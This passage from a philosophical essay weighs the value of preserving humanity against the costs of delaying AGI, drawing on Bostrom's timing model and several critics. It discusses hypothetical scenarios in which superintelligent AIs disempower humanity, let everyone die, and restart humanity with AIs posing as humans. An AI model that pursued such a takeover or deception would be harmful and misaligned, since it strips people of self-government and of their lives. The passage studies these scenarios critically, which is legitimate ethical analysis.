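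Frick cannot easily object that the communities would be too small, because he told Lenman that valuing humanity does not commit anyone to wanting more humans at one time. But he wants a flourishing form of life to continue, and a few villages could not carry on much of the present one. Five thousand people might keep the species going, but they could not keep alive its roughly 7,000 languages, or its orchestras, universities and religions. A single epidemic could also wipe out the communities. Shiller's proposal therefore works as a reply to someone who values the species, but much less well if they value what people do together.

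The disempowerment essay describes a far more comfortable coexistence, which its author thinks is a likely result of building AGI soon. Superintelligent AIs would control almost everything but leave humanity a tiny share of the universe's resources, and people could live as well as that share allowed. Because the AIs would have no use for human labour, they would have no motive to treat people as farmers treat factory-farmed animals. For this outcome, they would need only a slight concern for human welfare. By analogy, the author suggests that most people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took few resources.

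Readers of the essay doubted that humanity could rely on this. One called the balance very fragile, because humanity would go extinct if the AIs valued humans slightly less than another use of the same resources. Another cited Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving the earth enough sunlight might take about as small a share of the AIs' resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires do not give a couple of dollars to everyone who could use them. The author answered that humanity as a whole is much harder to overlook than one stranger, and that billionaires cannot afford to solve every problem of a given kind. This is a fair answer, but it makes $p_A$ depend on how future AIs will feel about us, which nobody can yet measure.

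In the same discussion the author allows that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans to start the new society. The author says this would still preserve "the future of humanity". Anyone who thinks that each generation must bring up the next would say that humanity had ended and that the AIs had made a replica. Even if the author is right, humanity could continue although more than eight billion people had died, so the rule has to count those deaths separately.

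### Survival or control

Whether comfortable coexistence is good enough depends on what has to continue. The hypothetical figures below describe the same two futures in three ways.

| What has to continue | Chance with enhancement first | Chance with AGI soon | Value needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 95% | 95% | None would be enough |
| Flourishing human communities | 90% | 85% | 20 times the forgone benefits |
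| Human self-government | 80% | 20% | 1.7 times the forgone benefits |

Two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about AGI, because one cares whether humans survive and the other cares whether they govern themselves. The second person's case looks much stronger, but she has to show that self-government has great value by itself. Many people would give up self-government to avoid extinction, so they must value it less than survival.

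There is a good case for giving it some weight. A nation ruled kindly by a foreign power may be richer than before and still regret its lost independence, as Williams's resisters would. Humans also now work together to make laws, argue about them and repeal the bad ones. If machines made every important decision, those activities would end or become a kind of game.

The disempowerment essay objects mainly to a different loss, which is that humanity would get almost none of the about four billion galaxies within reach. With so few resources, no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future humanity's share would run out sooner. The author thinks that waiting a thousand years for AGI would be a small loss by comparison.

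Wanting to preserve humanity gives little support to this complaint. Humans already govern themselves in many places, but they have not yet settled any galaxies. Losing the chance to do so would be a missed gain, and objecting to that loss reflects a wish for humanity to expand. Running out of resources is more relevant because it would shorten humanity's existence. But if the smaller share still lasted for billions of years, few people would think the shorter future settled what to do in the 2020s.

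### People who would die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Barnett, too, would put the lives of actual people before the survival of the species.

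Bostrom works out what would be best for people who already exist, leaving aside future generations and the interests of digital minds. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it stopped ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it immediately has a probability $x$ of killing everyone. The launch raises average life expectancy if

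$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

Since people can also wait, Bostrom adds a model in which safety research steadily lowers the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, $r$ the rate at which research reduces it, $m_0$ the yearly risk of death before AGI and $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful launch. The number of years to wait is

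$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the fall in the risk from AGI saves more expected years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results for research that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
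|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less as life gets longer | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

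Longer delays make sense mainly when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. For example, if the risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay under the second set of assumptions is 29 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the actual system. He therefore suggests that developers reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of his model, the best pause lasts a few months or years. Its length could depend on tests, so that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

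Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Embryo selection works so slowly that enhancement would make little difference within any of the delays in the table. tsvibt could reply that the model assumes steady progress in safety research, whereas he expects progress to speed up once much cleverer people are doing the research. A long wait could then be worthwhile even if most of the benefit came at the end.

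The model also overestimates how many people would die early in a delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, it assumes that everyone has a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are not old, so their risk is low now and rises later. With realistic death rates, the best delays would be longer than those in the table.

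The more basic limit is that Bostrom's model gives no weight to humanity's continuing after the present generation. He estimates $B$ but in effect sets $V$ to zero in the rule. His results therefore show that delay causes a large loss, but they cannot show that this loss is greater than humanity's value.

### Two ways to lose humanity

A rough calculation shows how much the harm of delay depends on how humanity might end. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, equal to roughly 15 per cent of the people now alive. Suppose AGI would have saved all of them, and that humanity is 15 percentage points less likely to continue if AGI comes soon.

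If humanity is less likely to continue because AGI might kill everyone, building AGI soon would also kill about 15 per cent of present people, on average. That loss nearly cancels what present people would lose by waiting, so $B$ is close to zero and even a small $V$ is enough to justify waiting. If humanity would instead die out peacefully after people stopped having children, building AGI soon would kill nobody, so $B$ would not shrink and $V$ would have to be 6.7 times as great to justify waiting.

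The wish to preserve humanity therefore has the most to outweigh when AGI is safe. If 1.2 billion people could each have lived another 1,400 years, the delay would deprive them of about 1.7 trillion years of life in total. Preserving humanity would have to be worth more than 11 trillion years of life, or about 1,400 extra years for every person on earth. Some people may think it is worth that much, but few will find this obvious.

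Fewer people would die during a delay to AGI if medicine could slow ageing without it. Bostrom gives an example in which age-related decline becomes 90 per cent slower within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then involve less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Anyone who favours delay therefore has a strong reason to support research on ageing, which could include biomedical enhancement.

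The disempowerment essay suggests cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It infers from the unpopularity of cryonics that few people who argue for fast AI progress really do so to save lives. This inference is unfair, because people can want very much to live and still think that freezing would not help them. One reader pointed out that nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse, and also doubted that a reconstructed person would have the same stream of experience.

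### AI people who may never exist

AGI might also benefit the AI systems themselves, if they were conscious. How much this counts against delaying AGI depends on whether those systems already exist.

Any conscious AI systems that exist during a delay would have interests that people must respect, but a ban on building more powerful AI would not require destroying them. Developers could store a system and restart it later, so switching it off need not be as bad for it as death is for a human. If nobody ever restarted it, though, it would lose its future as a person does by dying.

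It is harder to say how AI people who do not exist yet should count. Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that never existing harms nobody, so merely possible people have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If they are right, possible AI people may have claims too, and there could be an enormous number of them because digital minds would be easy to copy.

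Such claims would count much more heavily against a permanent ban than against a delay. A 20-year delay would take up 0.002 per cent of the life of a civilisation that lasted a million years. Most of the possible happy AI lives could still be created afterwards, although different AIs would probably live them. Someone who wants a permanent ban would have to reject the claims or explain why humanity's value outweighs them.

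A defender of preservation may want to appeal to the intuition of neutrality. Mogensen points out that this could backfire. Broome objected that neutrality is "greedy", meaning that adding people can cancel out the badness of other changes, and it can cancel out the goodness of good changes too. Humanity can continue only if new people are born, and their births might cancel out the value of its continuing. The same would be true of a machine future, which needs new machines. The defender could still say that people have a reason to sustain humanity, but might have to give up the claim that doing so makes the world better overall.

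### Uncertainty about humanity's value

Nobody can be sure that humanity has final value. According to Mogensen, most philosophers who think such uncertainty should affect decisions would weigh the value that each moral theory gives to an outcome by how likely the theory is to be true:

$$\sum_i \Pr(T_i)\,V_i$$

Suppose a politician thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that humanity's continuing is worth ten times the benefits forgone by waiting, and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth nothing beyond the welfare of individuals. Its expected value is then three times the forgone benefits. If waiting raises humanity's chance of continuing by 15 percentage points, the expected value must be at least 6.7 times the forgone benefits to justify waiting, so she should not wait. She should wait if the value in the 30 per cent case is more than about 22 times the forgone benefits, rather than ten.

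Under this method, a view that she probably rejects can determine what she does if it gives humanity enough value. The same is true of the view that a galaxy of happy machines is worth trillions of human lives, so she cannot consistently use the method to support delay and ignore it when considering the machines. Different theories may also lack a common unit. There is no exchange rate between happy lives and the survival of a form of life, and Mogensen describes the attempts to supply one as controversial.

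On some views, humanity's value is also smaller or even negative. Cohen wanted to conserve only things that are good on the whole, and Mogensen doubts that humanity clearly qualifies. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Humans have also driven other species to extinction at a rate comparable to the great mass extinctions, which should trouble anyone who wants to conserve valuable things. These objections are serious, but Nozick treats humankind as though it were a single criminal. A child born tomorrow has done nothing to lose her place in the world, and such crimes are no reason to give up the traditions of people who resisted them.

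### Losses that nobody can undo

One of Barnett's commenters wanted people to keep their options open. The same reasoning gives people a reason to wait even if they are unsure what humanity is worth.

The size of this reason depends on what people could learn. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that humanity is worth 20 times the forgone benefits, $B$, and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth nothing extra. If she has to choose now between the whole delay and none, the expected gain from waiting is $0.15\times 0.3\times 20B=0.9B$. That is less than $B$, so she should build AGI.

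Now suppose that the first tenth of the delay would tell her which view was right. If humanity had the value, she would complete the delay and gain $0.15\times 20B-B=2B$. If it did not, she would stop and lose only $0.1B$. On average she gains

$$0.3\times 2B-0.7\times 0.1B=0.53B$$

so she should at least begin to wait. The example is generous, because philosophers are unlikely to settle what humanity is worth in a few years. Researchers have a better chance of finding out whether AI systems are conscious and whether humans could live safely beside them, and either discovery could change the decision.

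The people who die during the delay cannot get their lives back either, so for a woman of 85, a ten-year pause may be as irreversible as extinction. Bostrom argues that the best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, ill or poor than for people who are young and comfortable, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster.

Bostrom responds to the objection that an 85-year-old has already had a full life. He argues that old age looks unattractive largely because it now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AGI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which makes it hard to claim that their remaining years matter little.

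A delay might also become permanent. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing AGI to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even if nobody wavered, each new set of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. A strict international ban would increase this danger, because no country could continue the work and the system enforcing the ban could become oppressive.

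These points weaken the claim that delay keeps every option open, because people who die before the delay ends lose the chance of a longer life. But the end of humanity would close off every human future, not only theirs. That difference supports a delay with a fixed end date, which governments would have to justify extending, over an indefinite ban. It also gives the 85-year-old a strong claim to any medical help that could be offered to her in the meantime.
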